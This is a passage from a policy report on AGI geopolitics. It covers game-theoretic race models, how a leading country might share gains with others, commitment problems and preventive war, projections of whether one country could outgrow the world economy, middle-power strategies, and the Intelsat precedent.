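The threshold also depends on how dangerous cutting corners seems. If a proportion p of the reckless country's wins end in disaster, caution is the better choice when x is greater than 1 − 3.5p. At a perceived danger of 5%, x has to exceed 0.825. Above about 29%, the country would be careful even if its rival's win were worth nothing to it. The stake therefore needs to be largest when governments believe that cutting corners is fairly safe.

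Now suppose the country expects its rival to cut safety rather than stay careful. If the country also cuts safety, each side wins half the time with the same 15% risk of disaster, so cutting safety is worth 0.425 + 0.425x. If it stays careful, it wins only 30% of the time and its rival wins safely 59.5% of the time, so staying careful is worth 0.3 + 0.595x. Staying careful is then the better choice only if x is above 0.735. Between 0.475 and 0.735, each country will be careful if it trusts the other to be careful and reckless if it doesn't. With a stake in that range, each country would therefore need some way to check the other's conduct.

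Caution is even harder to justify if the loser doubts that the winner will pay. Suppose the promised stake would raise x to 0.6, but the winner might keep everything, leaving the loser with 0. Caution would then make sense only if the loser were at least 79% confident of payment.

### Sharing the winner's prize

*Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (Tan, 2025) includes the transfer in its model of the race. Two countries decide when to deploy AGI. The leader pays a cost I to deploy it. The system is aligned with probability π, in which case it produces value V and the follower receives a share S of that value. Otherwise, each country loses D in a catastrophe. The leader's expected payoff is (1 − S)πV − (1 − π)D − I, and the follower's is SπV − (1 − π)D.

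The catastrophe appears in both payoffs, so it cancels out when a country compares leading with following. A country will rush to deploy if V exceeds I/((1 − 2S)π), however terrible the catastrophe would be. But deployment is worth its risks only if V exceeds (I + (1 − π)D)/((1 − S)π). Tan calls the gap between these thresholds the "suicide region", where countries deploy even though they expect to end up worse off.

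Suppose I is 10, D is 100 and π is 80%. If the winner keeps everything, countries rush once V passes 12.5, but deployment is worthwhile only once V passes 37.5. Giving the loser a 20% share, the limit that Bostrom suggests for one country's holding in an AGI company, raises the thresholds to about 21 and 47, so the gap between them doesn't narrow. It closes only when the loser's share reaches 40%, which puts both thresholds at 62.5. In this model, the necessary share rises with the harm a catastrophe would do. If D were 1,000, the loser would need almost 49%, nearly as much as the winner.

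That conclusion assumes that the follower in Tan's model gains no safety by waiting, because its rival deploys an equally dangerous system anyway. In the earlier example, cutting corners added a danger that waiting would have avoided, so greater danger did encourage restraint. Tan also discusses work by Abraham, Kavner and Moon, who find that mutual restraint can be stable among countries that have not yet begun to race if the harm from misalignment exceeds the advantage of moving first. Governments might therefore achieve more by agreeing on a modest share early than by offering a generous one near the end of the race.

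*A Pigouvian Matchmaker Mechanism for De-escalating the AGI Race* (2026) extends Tan's model with a voluntary fund that the racers would finance from the gains of the race. The money would speed up safety research, so waiting would reduce the danger faster.

*Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (Gan, 2026) models three companies instead of countries. Each chooses how much of its compute to spend on making AI more capable, and a catastrophe at any of them would destroy the value of all three. Half of the industry's value is a prize that a company is more likely to win if it arrives early. In the baseline, AI takes 18 months to go from automating machine-learning engineering to surpassing human experts in every field, and the chance of catastrophe is 75%.

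If arriving early no longer improves a laboratory's chance of winning the prize, all three laboratories slow down. The period lengthens to 55 months and the risk falls to 12%. An agreement to divide the prize equally would have the same effect, because each laboratory would expect a third of it whatever its speed. Under a common rule that set the best pace for the group, the period would be 69 months and the risk 6%.

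These figures overstate what is known about the contest's importance. Laboratories also race because each bears only a third of the danger it adds. If that cause is removed first, the contest explains much less of the difference between racing and the common rule. Averaged over the two orders of removing the causes, the contest's share is about 65%. Gan takes the 18 months and the 75% from a worked example by the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, and presents them as a scenario.

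### Bargaining with a leader that is getting stronger

The race models mostly take the loser's share as given. In practice, countries would have to bargain for it, and their share would depend on how well each side could do without a deal. Suppose the leader and a group of other countries can produce 100 units of value a year by cooperating. Without a deal, the leader would have 60 units and the others 10, amounts known as their outside options.

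The Nash bargaining solution is the division that maximises the product of the two sides' gains over their outside options. When they are dividing a fixed sum, each side gets its outside option plus half of what remains after both outside options are subtracted. Here 30 units remain, so the leader gets 75 and the others get 25.

| Situation | Leader's outside option | Others' outside option | Left to share | Split |
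|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting point | 60 | 10 | 30 | 75/25 |
| Others gain leverage | 40 | 10 | 50 | 65/35 |
| Leader automates what it used to import | 90 | 10 | 0 | 90/10 |

Leverage works by making the leader worse off without a deal. If the others could withhold machines or materials worth 20 units to the leader, their share would rise by 10, even if they never carried out the threat. If such an embargo would also cut their own outside option from 10 to 5, they would get 32.5 instead of 35.

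The others could also improve their own alternative to a deal. If they built enough computing power and skill to get 30 units on their own, the split would again be 65/35. They could do this without threatening the leader, which may matter to countries that rely on it for their defence.

Automation reverses these gains. AI might let the leader make for itself what it now buys abroad, or grow so fast that foreign trade hardly matters to it. Once the leader's outside option reaches 90, there is nothing left to bargain over, and the other countries get only what they could have had alone.

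### Broken promises and preventive war

The same example illustrates the commitment problem. Suppose the leader promises today to keep the 75/25 split permanently. After automation, it could get 90 units a year by walking away, 15 more than by keeping its promise. The leader may be sincere now and still fail to persuade the others, because its future government will face different incentives.

The political scientist James Fearon used this problem in 1995 to help explain why states fight. War destroys things that the two sides could have divided, so there should always be a settlement that both prefer to fighting. But a declining state may fight if its rising opponent cannot commit to honouring the settlement later. In 2006 Robert Powell argued that the problem arises from large, rapid shifts in power, when the rising side cannot give up enough beforehand to make up for what it will later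 take.

Suppose, in the bargaining example, that the leader will automate in a year and the new balance will last for the following 15 years. If the others do nothing, they can expect 10 units a year after automation, or 150 in total. If they attacked the leader's data centres now, they would get nothing this year, but they would prevent the automation and have 20 units a year afterwards, or 300 in total. Even if the leader gave them all 100 units produced this year, they would have only 250 by staying at peace.

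So the others attack, although both sides would have preferred the original promise. Over the 16 years, a 75/25 split would have given the others 400 units and the leader 1,200. If the leader were left with 60 units a year after the attack, it would have only 900 in total.

*Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (2026) notes that states have fought preventive wars for fear of a rival's decisive advantage. It considers this unlikely over AI at present, because policymakers may dismiss superintelligence as science fiction and because attacking a nuclear-armed country over seemingly harmless research would be extremely risky. *The Manhattan Trap* (2025) presents war as a greater danger. It argues that a state can race to superintelligence without a serious risk of war only if its adversaries do not grasp what is at stake, cannot see the project, or think they can win.

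Uncertainty about what the leader will do helps to keep the peace. In the example, the others would attack if they were sure that the leader would automate and break its promise. If they thought this less than about 44% likely, they would do better to accept 25 units and wait. *Demonstrating Restraint* (2026), a study of how the United States could credibly promise not to trample its adversaries, reaches a similar conclusion without these numbers. A government that was confident of both American dominance and American hostility would be very hard to convince. The promise could work much better on a government that was unsure, because it would only have to keep fear below the level that triggers an attack.

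### Ways to make a promise hold

The leader could pay in advance, but in the example it would have to hand over 150 units at once to make peace as attractive as an attack. That is one and a half times what both sides produce in a year, so the leader would need savings or loans. The recipient might also take the money and carry on. Stafford and Trager point out in a preliminary draft, *The IAEA Solution* (2022), that a lump sum cannot stop a lagging country from racing unless some authority can enforce the contract.

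Instalments have the opposite weakness, because the leader pulls further ahead while the laggard stays out of the race and so has less reason to keep paying. The laggard can foresee when payments will stop, so it would resume racing shortly before then. The leader can foresee that and would stop paying even earlier, and by the same reasoning the deal may unravel back to the beginning. Stafford and Trager find that cash deals can survive in some conditions, particularly when discoveries come slowly. Such deals are most fragile when research moves quickly but the decisive breakthrough is still far away.

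Their alternative is for the leader to share know-how. Each time the leader makes a discovery, it passes on an older one, and in return the laggard stops its own research. The gap stays constant, so the laggard could still rejoin the race if the leader cheated. But the deal works only if the gap is the right size. In one of their numerical cases, the leader must be exactly two discoveries ahead. If it is one ahead, the laggard would rather race, and if it is three or more ahead, the leader would rather keep its discoveries.

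This could suit a serious competitor such as China better than a middle power. A country with no realistic chance of building frontier AI cannot threaten to resume a race, so it needs some other leverage over the leader.

Assets held abroad could provide one. Suppose the other countries own data centres and factories on their own soil that produce 15 units a year and that the leader cannot take or disable. After automation, the leader's outside option would be 75 instead of 90, and the others' would be 25 instead of 10. The split would stay at 75/25 without anyone having to keep a promise.

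But the assets must be useful without the leader's cooperation. A data centre in Europe is worth much less if it runs only American models that the supplier can withdraw. Share certificates in a foreign vault offer even less protection, because the company's machines, staff and profits remain in the leader's territory. Overseas assets would also be unsafe if the leader were willing to seize them by force.

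Inspectors can tell the other countries that the leader has broken its word, but they cannot punish it. Young (2025), in *Who's Driving?*, assumes that audits catch 80% of violations and finds that cooperation between developers still depends on credible punishment as well as affordable checks. The paper only sketches its proofs, but the general point is familiar from arms control. Perfect inspection may not be essential, since Stafford and Trager find some cases in which know-how deals hold even though one side cannot observe the other's compliance at all.

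The effect of inspections depends on what the inspectors reveal. Evidence that a rival is following safety rules could move countries from recklessness to caution when x is between 0.475 and 0.735. Judging by the race models, evidence that the rival is close behind could have the opposite effect. Inspectors would ideally report on conduct without ranking countries' capabilities publicly, but it would be difficult to learn enough about conduct without revealing something about capabilities.

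Joint control of hardware addresses the source of the problem most directly, because it reduces what the leader could gain by breaking the agreement. If the others could switch off enough chips to lower the leader's later outside option from 90 to 60, the 75/25 split would return. The switch would have to keep working after the leader had grown stronger, which is when the weaknesses of physical controls matter most. A leader that foresaw the loss might also secretly build more hardware elsewhere. Joint control can therefore protect the agreement for a while, but how long depends on how quickly the leader can replace the chips that others control.

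These measures would be stronger together. For instance, inspectors could watch for new data centres outside the joint system, and assets abroad would support the other countries if they used the switch.

### The argument for a single leader

Giving other countries a stake could backfire if it helped them become competitors, and the race models considerably support this objection. In Armstrong and colleagues' version with public information, the leading team's safety level equals its lead divided by enmity. If its lead is 0.4 and enmity is 0.8, its safety level is 0.5. If it then shares technology that halves its lead, safety falls to 0.25 unless enmity falls too, and enmity would have to fall to 0.4 to restore safety to 0.5. If money could lower enmity to 0.4 without narrowing the lead, the leader would choose complete safety.

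More competitors usually increase the risk of catastrophe. Gan's baseline gives a 53% chance of catastrophe with two laboratories, 75% with three and 81% with four or five. Armstrong and colleagues find an exception when skill matters a great deal and teams know only their own capabilities. In that case, only weak teams take risks, and a weak team is less likely to win when it has more competitors. Relying on this exception would be rash because companies and governments watch each other closely.

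The most dangerous recipient may be one that is behind but still has a chance of winning. *Safety Not Guaranteed* (Stafford, Trager and Dafoe, 2022), another preliminary draft, models two states that can either deploy a risky technology now or wait until they understand it better. If enmity is high and the laggard's cruder technology works fairly well, the laggard gambles on it. It becomes more careful if it catches up, because it can then get the same performance more safely. A laggard with little hope of winning is often the safest, since it has no reason to gamble.

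Partial help could therefore increase the danger by turning a hopeless laggard into a capable one, though enough help to bring it level might reduce the danger again. Stafford and colleagues consider whether third countries should help a laggard catch up or help the leader move out of reach. They find that either might work in a dangerous moment, but they warn against treating this as a general rule and suggest that reducing enmity may be more effective. In their model, more enmity never lowers the risk.

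The case for one cautious leader also assumes that the leader will use its advantage to be cautious. In the two-firm model of *Cooperating against Catastrophe* (2026), both firms race until the leader is a chosen distance beyond what safety research can support. The leader then pauses until safety research or its rival, which never pauses, catches up. A bigger lead would allow a longer pause, but only after the leader had gone beyond what was known to be safe.

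A leader that believes it is unusually responsible may rush even more, which Tan calls the saviour's trap. In the earlier numerical example, countries rushed to deploy once AGI was worth 12.5. If a country thinks its own system has an 80% chance of being safe but its rival's has only 70%, that threshold falls to zero. Each country may believe its own system is the safer one, in which case at least one of them must be wrong.

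One developer's caution may also achieve little if the others continue. Gan finds that when one laboratory adopts the pace set by the common rule, its rivals slow only partway to that pace. A leader far enough ahead could ignore its rivals for a while, but it would need to know how far ahead it was.

A more basic problem with using these models to defend a single leader is that they mainly measure the risk of a disaster, so a safe victory counts as a success even if the winner then dominates everyone else. *The Manhattan Trap* argues that the controllers of a superintelligent system would have enough power at home to overwhelm democratic checks. A country worried about this could reasonably accept a somewhat higher risk of accidents for a lower risk of tyranny, though the models don't show how much higher.

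The objection therefore applies mainly to giving countries model weights, chips or know-how. A share of the profits, medical benefits or votes over deployment can make a country value another's victory more, with much less risk that it will join the race itself.

### What the models leave out

These models almost entirely leave out middle powers. Nearly all the players are racers, whereas the Netherlands and India matter mainly as suppliers, customers and possible members of a coalition. The bargaining example treats all the other countries as one group, which assumes away their hardest task, staying united. The leader could offer one supplier a separate deal, and each country would be tempted to let another bear the losses from an embargo.

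The models also treat a country as a single actor with stable aims. A government might want to keep its promise while a company or a faction within the state wanted to break it. A group that seized power could take control of the country's AI without caring about its treaties. But domestic courts or shareholders might make a promise harder to break than the bargaining example suggests.

Most versions of the model assume that a disaster is worse than losing. Armstrong and colleagues mention teams that hate each other enough to prefer a disaster to a rival's victory, but leave them out of the analysis. It would be hard to persuade a government with that preference to be cautious, whatever share of the profits it was offered. The models also treat enmity as fixed, although a generous stake might gradually build trust, and one that the leader used for blackmail would reduce it.

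Several models treat AI development as a race that ends when one competitor wins. If AI instead improves in many smaller steps, countries will have repeated chances to reward good behaviour and punish bad behaviour, and no single win may be worth a great risk. That would make the commitment problem milder, as would a rise in the leader's outside option from 60 to 65 over a decade instead of a jump to 90. Bargaining theory doesn't determine which is more likely, because that depends on how quickly AI lets one economy outgrow or replace the others.

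## Projections of whether one country could outgrow the rest

How long other countries keep their bargaining power depends on how quickly AI lets the leader grow without them. In Forethought's *Could one country outgrow the rest of the world?* (2025), Tom Davidson asks whether the leading country could gain a decisive strategic advantage through growth alone, without attacking anyone or breaking international norms. He calls the essay speculative and leaves out the possibility that other countries would use force to stop the leader.

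### Growth that speeds up

In recent history, economies have doubled their output roughly every 30 years. If two countries grow at the same steady rate, their relative size never changes. The American economy is about eight times the size of Britain's, and it still would be in a century if both kept growing at that rate.

Davidson expects AGI to change the pattern. Once AI systems and robots can do nearly all work, a country can spend its output on building more of them, which raises output further. The growth rate would then rise as the economy grew, which is called superexponential growth. His graphs use the equation Y(t) = Y0/(1 − k·Y0·t), where Y0 is a country's starting output, t is the number of years and k is a constant. The growth rate equals k times current output, so an economy twice as large grows twice as fast.

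In a hypothetical case, two blocs neither trade with nor learn from each other. One starts with 60 units of output and the other with 40, and k is 1/6000.

| Year | Larger bloc: output (growth rate) | Smaller bloc: output (growth rate) | Larger bloc's share |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 60 (1%) | 40 (0.7%) | 60% |
| 50 | 120 (2%) | 60 (1%) | 67% |
| 90 | 600 (10%) | 100 (1.7%) | 86% |
| 99 | 6,000 (100%) | 118 (2%) | 98% |

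The smaller bloc follows the same path as the larger one, 50 years behind, reaching 60 units in year 50 and 120 in year 100. That delay matters little while growth is 1%, but a great deal once output doubles within a year. Davidson makes the same point with faster starting growth. At today's growth rate of 3% a year, a leader whose economy is 50% larger is about 14 years ahead. If output doubled every two years, a 14-year lead would amount to seven doublings, and the leader's economy would be 128 times the size of the follower's.

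The equation gives infinite output in year 100, so it must stop holding before then. Davidson thinks growth would eventually run into the limits of technology, though perhaps only after labour and infrastructure had begun doubling in weeks. Where those limits lie matters a great deal. If neither bloc in the example could ever produce more than 600 units, the larger one would have 86% of their combined output when it reached that limit in year 90, and the smaller one would catch up 50 years later.

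### Why half of world output is the threshold

Countries that trade with each other grow as a group. The United States produces about a quarter of world output. If it stopped trading with other countries while they kept trading among themselves, they would grow faster and the American share would shrink towards zero. But a country with more than half of world output can refuse to trade and still outgrow everyone else, which gives it a strong outside option in any bargain.

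Davidson thinks it plausible that the United States could go from a quarter of world output to more than half. His benchmark is the industrial revolution, with Britain's share rising from about 1% in 1500 to 8% in 1900. An eightfold rise in the ratio of American output to everyone else's, from 1:3 today to 8:3, would give the United States a little over 70% of the total. The same multiplication would take China from about 20% to two-thirds. However, Britain's rise took 400 years, and at the end of it other countries still produced 92% of the world's output. The precedent shows that an industrial leader can greatly increase its share, but it is weak support for any particular figure.

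A group of countries could pass half of world output much sooner than a single country could. By Davidson's rounded figures, the United States produces 25% of world output, the EU 15%, Japan 4%, Britain 3%, Canada 2% and Australia 1.5%. Together they produce 50.5%, so losing even Australia would take the group below half. Adding South Korea and Taiwan would widen the margin a little.

A majority this thin would take a long time to matter. With blocs of 51 and 49 units and the same k as before, the larger one would have only 62% after 110 years, but 89% after 117. Still, the figures show that America's allies have something valuable to offer besides machines, since the United States already belongs to the larger bloc, but only if they are in it too.

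Members of a bloc trying to outgrow everyone else might hesitate to cooperate, for fear that some of them would later be left behind in the same way. Davidson imagines 100 people with equal shares of the economy, 51 of whom form a bloc and outgrow the other 49. Nothing then stops 26 of the 51 from doing the same to the remaining 25. He suggests several reasons why this fear might not deter a bloc. Its members might simply take the risk, share an ideology that keeps them together, or use AI to make binding promises to one another. If the bloc is a single country, its government can prevent a split. He finds the points about ideology and government the most convincing.

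Neither is very reassuring for a junior ally. In the group Davidson lists, the United States has 25 of the 50.5 points, just under half. Once the rest of the world was economically irrelevant, the United States and Australia could outgrow Europe, Japan, Britain and Canada in the same way. A shared commitment to democracy might prevent this, but only while the members remain democracies. Allies therefore have good reason to settle their shares and rights before they help the leader outgrow other countries.

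### Doing without foreign suppliers

No country makes everything that growth requires. If the United States stopped trading, it would have to rediscover what ASML knows about chipmaking machines before it could produce more advanced chips. Davidson accepts that the economic damage would be severe, but doubts that it would keep other countries from being outgrown. He imagines a sudden break in trade that cuts every country's output to a third of its previous level. The American share of world output would not change, so if it was above half before the break, it would stay above half.

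That conclusion depends on the damage being equal. Suppose the United States produces 60 units of output and everyone else 40. If both fall to a third, the split is 20 to 13.3, and the American share is still 60%. If American output falls to a fifth instead, because the others withhold the inputs it needs most, the split is 12 to 13.3 and the American share is 47%. Suppliers would keep their leverage as long as they could make a break hurt the leader more than it hurt them.

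The leader could also avoid a sudden break by replacing foreign suppliers one at a time, which Davidson considers especially plausible. Rapid growth would shorten the recovery from any output lost in the process. An economy that fell to a third of its former output would need 37 years to recover at 3% annual growth, but only about 19 months if output doubled every year. A government might well accept that delay in return for lasting dominance, particularly if its people were growing richer throughout.

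### Copying as a brake

Davidson takes the objection about technology diffusion most seriously. Countries behind the leader can copy techniques that the leader has to discover. Japan and China grew much faster than the United States in the twentieth century by adopting technology that already existed.

AI has spread in the same way. The Chinese company DeepSeek built its R1 model by copying and improving on American training methods. OpenAI's announcement of o1, a model that reasons at length before it answers, included a graph showing that performance rose with the computing power spent on each answer. Davidson thinks the announcement alone made similar systems much easier to build. Competitors can also train their own models on the outputs of any model sold over the internet, and take apart any robot or chip they manage to buy.

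A government could try to stop other countries from learning its technology through trade, but it would have to block sales that make its own companies richer. When an American company sells a robot to a German firm, both profit, and German engineers also learn how to build robots. The seller has no reason to count that transfer of knowledge as a cost, so the government would have to ban the sale or charge for the knowledge. Either policy would give the country a larger share of a smaller world economy, but leave it poorer than it could have been. American companies would resist, and so would many voters if the policy meant shutting out other democracies. The government may also have no agreed goal to enforce. AI Frontiers' *In the Race for AI Supremacy, Can Countries Stay Neutral?* describes continuing disagreement within both superpowers about what winning the AI race would mean.

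Davidson tentatively concludes that the leading country could probably outgrow the rest, but only through a determined and well-coordinated effort to stop its technology from spreading abroad. He sees two ways this might happen. The more likely is that the United States and its allies extend their current controls on AI chips to outgrow authoritarian countries. The other is that a small group seizes power, uses obedient AI systems to run the government and much of the economy, and blocks whatever trade it likes. This second possibility strengthens the case for giving other countries stakes, because a coup would remove the domestic opposition that normally keeps technology flowing to other countries.

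A single company would have less trouble coordinating. Davidson considers a firm with a temporary monopoly on the best AI that acquires $1 trillion of factories and machines and has nine months before competitors catch up. It would have to double its own capital every month to overtake the roughly $400 trillion of physical capital in the rest of the world. He thinks this is possible but unlikely, partly because the firm's government would have strong reasons to step in.

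### If only the leader has the best AI

Critics of the essay replied that copying happens at human speed. If AI let one country advance 100 times faster than normal, engineers elsewhere would still need months or years to take apart a new product, understand it and set up a factory. A six-month lag would equal 50 years of ordinary progress, and the copy would be obsolete before it went on sale. Leaks would also become rare, because fewer humans would know the secrets and a company staffed by AI systems would have no employees for spies to recruit.

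Davidson answered that AI should speed up copying at least as much as invention, since people copying a technology start with more clues. He agreed that spying would decline, but thought that most technology spreads because companies sell and publish it. The two sides disagreed partly because the critics assumed that other countries would have only human engineers or much weaker AI, while Davidson assumed that they would have powerful AI too, rented from American companies or built in China. He conceded that if the leader's software improved extremely fast, a six-month gap might be too wide for Germany to close with Chinese models.

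So the argument depends on whether other countries keep access to good AI while the physical economy is being transformed. In *The Industrial Explosion*, Davidson and Hadshar (2025) expect the rapid build-up of robots and factories to start after the rapid improvement of software and to proceed more slowly. If software progress levels off years before robot growth does, other countries could obtain equally good AI in time to compete. The critics expected the two phases to overlap, in which case the leader might have most of the useful machinery before anyone else caught up.

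A more pessimistic projection, *Modeling the geopolitics of AI development*, assumes that the outcome depends overwhelmingly on access to AI capabilities. Once AI has automated most AI research, the best system also improves fastest, so the leader's advantage can only grow. On that view, a country's share of world output matters less than its share of computing power, of which the United States already has around three-quarters.

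Earlier industrial revolutions give some support to the opposite view. Research that Stanford HAI published on them finds that technologies with many uses, such as electricity, shifted power between countries by spreading slowly through many industries. Having plenty of ordinary engineers and close links between research and business helped countries more than being first to invent. But people did the engineering in all those cases, and the critics' argument depends on that no longer being true.

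### Who gains when the factories are abroad

Davidson expects most manufacturing to take place outside the United States even if it has a large lead in AI. AI provides thinking, which is most valuable when combined with workers, machines and raw materials, and most of these are in other countries. For example, American AI systems would guide German workers in using German factories to build better robots. Those robots would then build the next generation in Germany, so production would remain spread across the world.

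The income from this could be divided in very different ways. Suppose AI adds 100 units to world output, all the AI companies are American, and foreigners own three-quarters of the other inputs. If the AI companies keep 20 units, the owners of the other inputs share 80, and 60 of those go abroad. If the AI companies keep 80, only 15 go abroad. The split would depend largely on competition, because rival AI companies would have to cut their prices, while a monopolist could keep most of the gain. A later Forethought post on how middle powers could protect themselves notes that companies that invent widely useful technologies have often kept only a small fraction of the value they create, and suggests that secure access to the best AI might be enough to keep middle powers economically relevant indefinitely.

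Critics compared the foreign factories to the mines, railways and plantations that Europeans built in their colonies, which gave the local population little power. Davidson found the comparison chilling, but pointed out that whatever a factory in Germany produces counts as German output, and the German government can tax it. The critics accepted that the taxes would raise substantial money, but doubted that it would buy anything decisive, because the leader would keep its best AI and machines for itself.

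Both sides are right about different situations. Tax revenue can buy advanced technology if at least two suppliers compete to sell it, but may buy nothing important if there is only one. Hosting a factory would give Germany little control if the factory, like a European data centre, ran on American models that the supplier could withdraw. Germany would have leverage only if the leader needed the factory's products and could not soon make them elsewhere. Otherwise, Germany would receive income only for as long as the leader allowed it.

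### Most economists expect nothing like this

Davidson acknowledges that most economists do not expect AGI to speed up growth significantly. The best evidence comes from a Forecasting Research Institute survey of 69 leading economists, 52 AI industry and policy experts and other groups, conducted between October 2025 and February 2026. The working paper on the survey, *Forecasting the Economic Effects of AI*, reports that the median respondent in every group, including employees of AI companies, expected the US economy to grow by 2.5% a year, only slightly above the usual official and private forecasts.

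The economists forecast modest growth even when they assumed rapid progress in AI. The survey described a "rapid" scenario for 2030, in which AI invents important technologies on its own, runs businesses as well as a highly competent chief executive and operates robots that can do every task in an automated factory. The economists gave this scenario a 14% chance on average. Assuming it happened, the median economist forecast growth of 3.5% in 2050, with an 80% chance that the true figure would fall between 1% and 7%.

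They mostly cited obstacles outside the laboratory. Electricity, cars and personal computers took decades to raise productivity. Power stations, chip factories and data centres take years to build. Work that still needs people would hold back the rest of the economy, while ageing populations, trade wars and political instability would offset some of the gains. Several economists noted that no developed economy has sustained growth above 10%.

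Most of these points are weaker if machines can replace people in nearly all work and build more of themselves, as Davidson assumes. No such economy has existed, so history cannot settle the question. But the survey should lower confidence in his projection considerably, because respondents who accepted something close to his premise about technology still rejected his conclusion about growth.

### When leverage would run out

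A simple calculation shows how much the disagreement about growth matters to other countries. Suppose the rest of the world grows at 2.5% a year, and the United States, which now produces a quarter of world output, grows at a faster constant rate.

| US growth per year | Years until the US has 50% | Years until the US has 90% |
|---|---|---|
| 3.5% (economists' median in the rapid scenario) | 113 | 340 |
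| 7% (top of their 80% range) | 26 | 77 |
| 20% | 7 | 21 |
| 100% | 1.6 | 4.9 |

Other countries could keep their economic leverage for generations if the economists are right, but if output doubled every year, they might lose it before they could negotiate a treaty.

Other countries' leverage would weaken as the leader's share of world output grew. While the leader has less than half, the others can threaten to trade among themselves and outgrow it. Once it has more than half, they can threaten only to impose a temporary cost by cutting off trade, and that cost falls as growth speeds up and the leader replaces foreign machines. A country that supplies something irreplaceable could keep its leverage past the halfway point, while one that sells only ordinary goods could lose it much earlier.

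A country might also become a military danger before it dominates the world economy. In the Forethought podcast *When will AI transform the physical world?*, Davidson and MacAskill discuss whether having twice a rival's output could amount to a 30-year technological lead, enough for military dominance. In the example of the two blocs, the larger one reaches that ratio in year 50, with only 67% of world output. But the 30-year figure makes sense only if knowledge has already stopped spreading between countries. When knowledge does spread, the size of an economy is a poor measure of its technology. The American economy is eight times as large as Britain's, yet British technology is not generations behind.

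Nuclear weapons further weaken the link between wealth and domination. The American economy is about 15 times the size of Russia's and 1,000 times the size of North Korea's, yet the United States cannot dictate to either. Davidson replies that a country with a large enough technological lead might eventually be able to destroy an opponent's nuclear forces before the opponent could retaliate. Until then, nuclear weapons give Britain and France a protection that Japan and Canada lack.

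A temporary lead could become permanent if the leader used it to claim resources that nobody owns yet. Less than a billionth of the sun's energy reaches the Earth, so a country that controlled the rest could stay ahead even after everyone had the same technology. Davidson leaves open whether a country with 60% of world output could take much more than 60% of those resources. Other governments would probably find it easier to agree on shares of space before anyone can exploit it.

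The later Forethought post concludes that middle powers lose leverage the longer they wait. Their strongest source of leverage is that the United States needs their help to stay ahead of China, and this may remain true for a while after the software race ends. The podcast raises the possibility that authoritarian governments would be better at building factories quickly, so China could lose the race to AGI and still win the industrial contest that follows.

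The post recommends that middle powers use this leverage in two stages. They should first secure access to frontier AI on the same commercial terms as American companies, for example by hosting secure data centres in return for guaranteed access. They should then demand that any superintelligence the United States builds refuse to attack other countries or violate their sovereignty. The United States could still grow as rich as it liked, and other countries could be poorer but safe.

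Such a refusal protects nobody if the United States can retrain the system, switch it off or build another. To make the promise binding, Americans would have to hand over military and political power to AI permanently, which the post admits might seem insane to them. Doing so would also replace the danger of a dominant state with dependence on an AI system that no government could correct. Gradual steps, such as requiring military AI to obey international law, seem more achievable, but a determined government could reverse them.

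### Carnegie's four scenarios

Countries can plan for several possible futures instead of betting on one growth rate. In *How Middle Powers Can Survive the AI Race* (2026), Alasdair Phillips-Robins, Teddy Tawil and Sam Winter-Levy of the Carnegie Endowment build four scenarios from the speed of progress at the frontier and the "frontier premium", their term for the gap between the best AI systems and open-source or other cheap alternatives. They name the scenarios Chokepoint World, Transform or Die, Tiered Access and Adopt for Advantage, and argue that each calls for a different strategy.

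Chokepoint World combines fast progress with a large premium and is the closest of the four to Davidson's fears. More computing power keeps producing much better models, and the United States keeps its lead in chips partly through export controls. Its AI companies learn to protect their methods and prevent distillation, in which a developer trains a weaker model on the outputs of a stronger one. The gap between American and Chinese systems therefore widens. As models gain dangerous cyber and military abilities, American security agencies press for tighter limits on who may use them, and they may be more willing to do so after Washington briefly withdrew foreign access in June 2026. The best strategy for some middle powers is to hold a position in the AI supply chain, or another source of mutual dependence, that makes the United States reluctant to cut them off.

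A large premium makes losing access more harmful because the substitutes are much worse, while fast progress shortens the time available to respond. If progress is slow, a country that loses access to a much better model may still have years to build or buy an alternative. If the premium is small, it can switch to a cheap model with little loss, and its prospects depend more on how well its companies use AI than on US goodwill. Domination through AI is much more plausible when the premium is large and progress is fast. Davidson reaches a similar conclusion from growth theory, since his argument depends on rapid growth and a leader that can stop others from copying it.

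Governments have to choose a strategy before they know which scenario they will face. Some are building national models, some want to pool their resources, and others are promoting adoption or backing entirely new kinds of AI. Winter-Levy and his co-authors recommend looking for chokepoints because they are useful in almost every scenario and most useful in the most dangerous ones. Where the right choice is unclear, they advise governments to keep their options open, gather information and insure against the worst outcomes. They also warn against waiting for certainty. Taiwan, for example, would be worse off today if it had not invested in semiconductors in the early 1980s, when success was uncertain.

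Pooling resources to build a frontier model is a more expensive form of insurance. Reed, summarising an interview with Anton Leicht, gives a cost of about $500 billion over four years for a group of allied democracies. The later Forethought post advises middle powers against developing frontier AI on the grounds that they would probably fail to catch up. If the premium is small, the project would add little to what cheap models already provide. A large premium would make the project far more valuable but also more likely to fall behind, so the case for it is strongest if the gap is large enough to matter but the group could still close it.

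### Warning signs

The value of k in Davidson's equation is assumed, since nobody has measured it for an economy run by AI. Halving it in the example would put every date twice as far in the future but leave the sequence of shares unchanged. Such projections can therefore show what would have to be true for one country to outgrow the rest, and which events would come first, but they can't provide a date or a probability. Segal similarly argues in *The AI Balance of Power* that AI's effect on geopolitics depends on how the technology develops, which is hard to predict, and that superintelligence is not guaranteed.

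National output would be a poor warning sign even if the argument were correct. In the example, the larger bloc's share rises by 7 percentage points in the first 50 years and by 31 in the next 49, including 12 in the last nine. A government that waited to see the danger in economic statistics would have lost most of its leverage by then. Better early signs would be a widening gap between the best models and the cheap ones, longer delays before competitors can copy a new product, and the leader starting to replace foreign chipmaking machines with its own.

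## Historical cases of shared ownership and aid: Intelsat, post-war Europe and Galileo

Leading states have shared important industries with other countries before, and the terms they agreed show what partners can get and how long they keep it. The closest precedent is Intelsat, which the United States founded with its allies in 1964 and which MacAskill used as the model for his Forethought proposal. The Marshall Plan and the European Coal and Steel Community began after the Second World War, while the United States was helping to rebuild Western Europe. European governments later spent billions on Galileo to avoid depending on a navigation signal that the United States provided for free.

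### Why the United States shared its satellites

The United States could have built a communications satellite network by itself because it had a large technical lead and plenty of money, according to Forethought's *Intelsat as a Model for International AGI Governance* (2025). But the US government committed itself to an international system before consulting any partners. Congress created a private company, Comsat, in 1962 to set it up with other countries. Comsat raised $200 million from investors and ordered its first satellite before any foreign government had signed an agreement.

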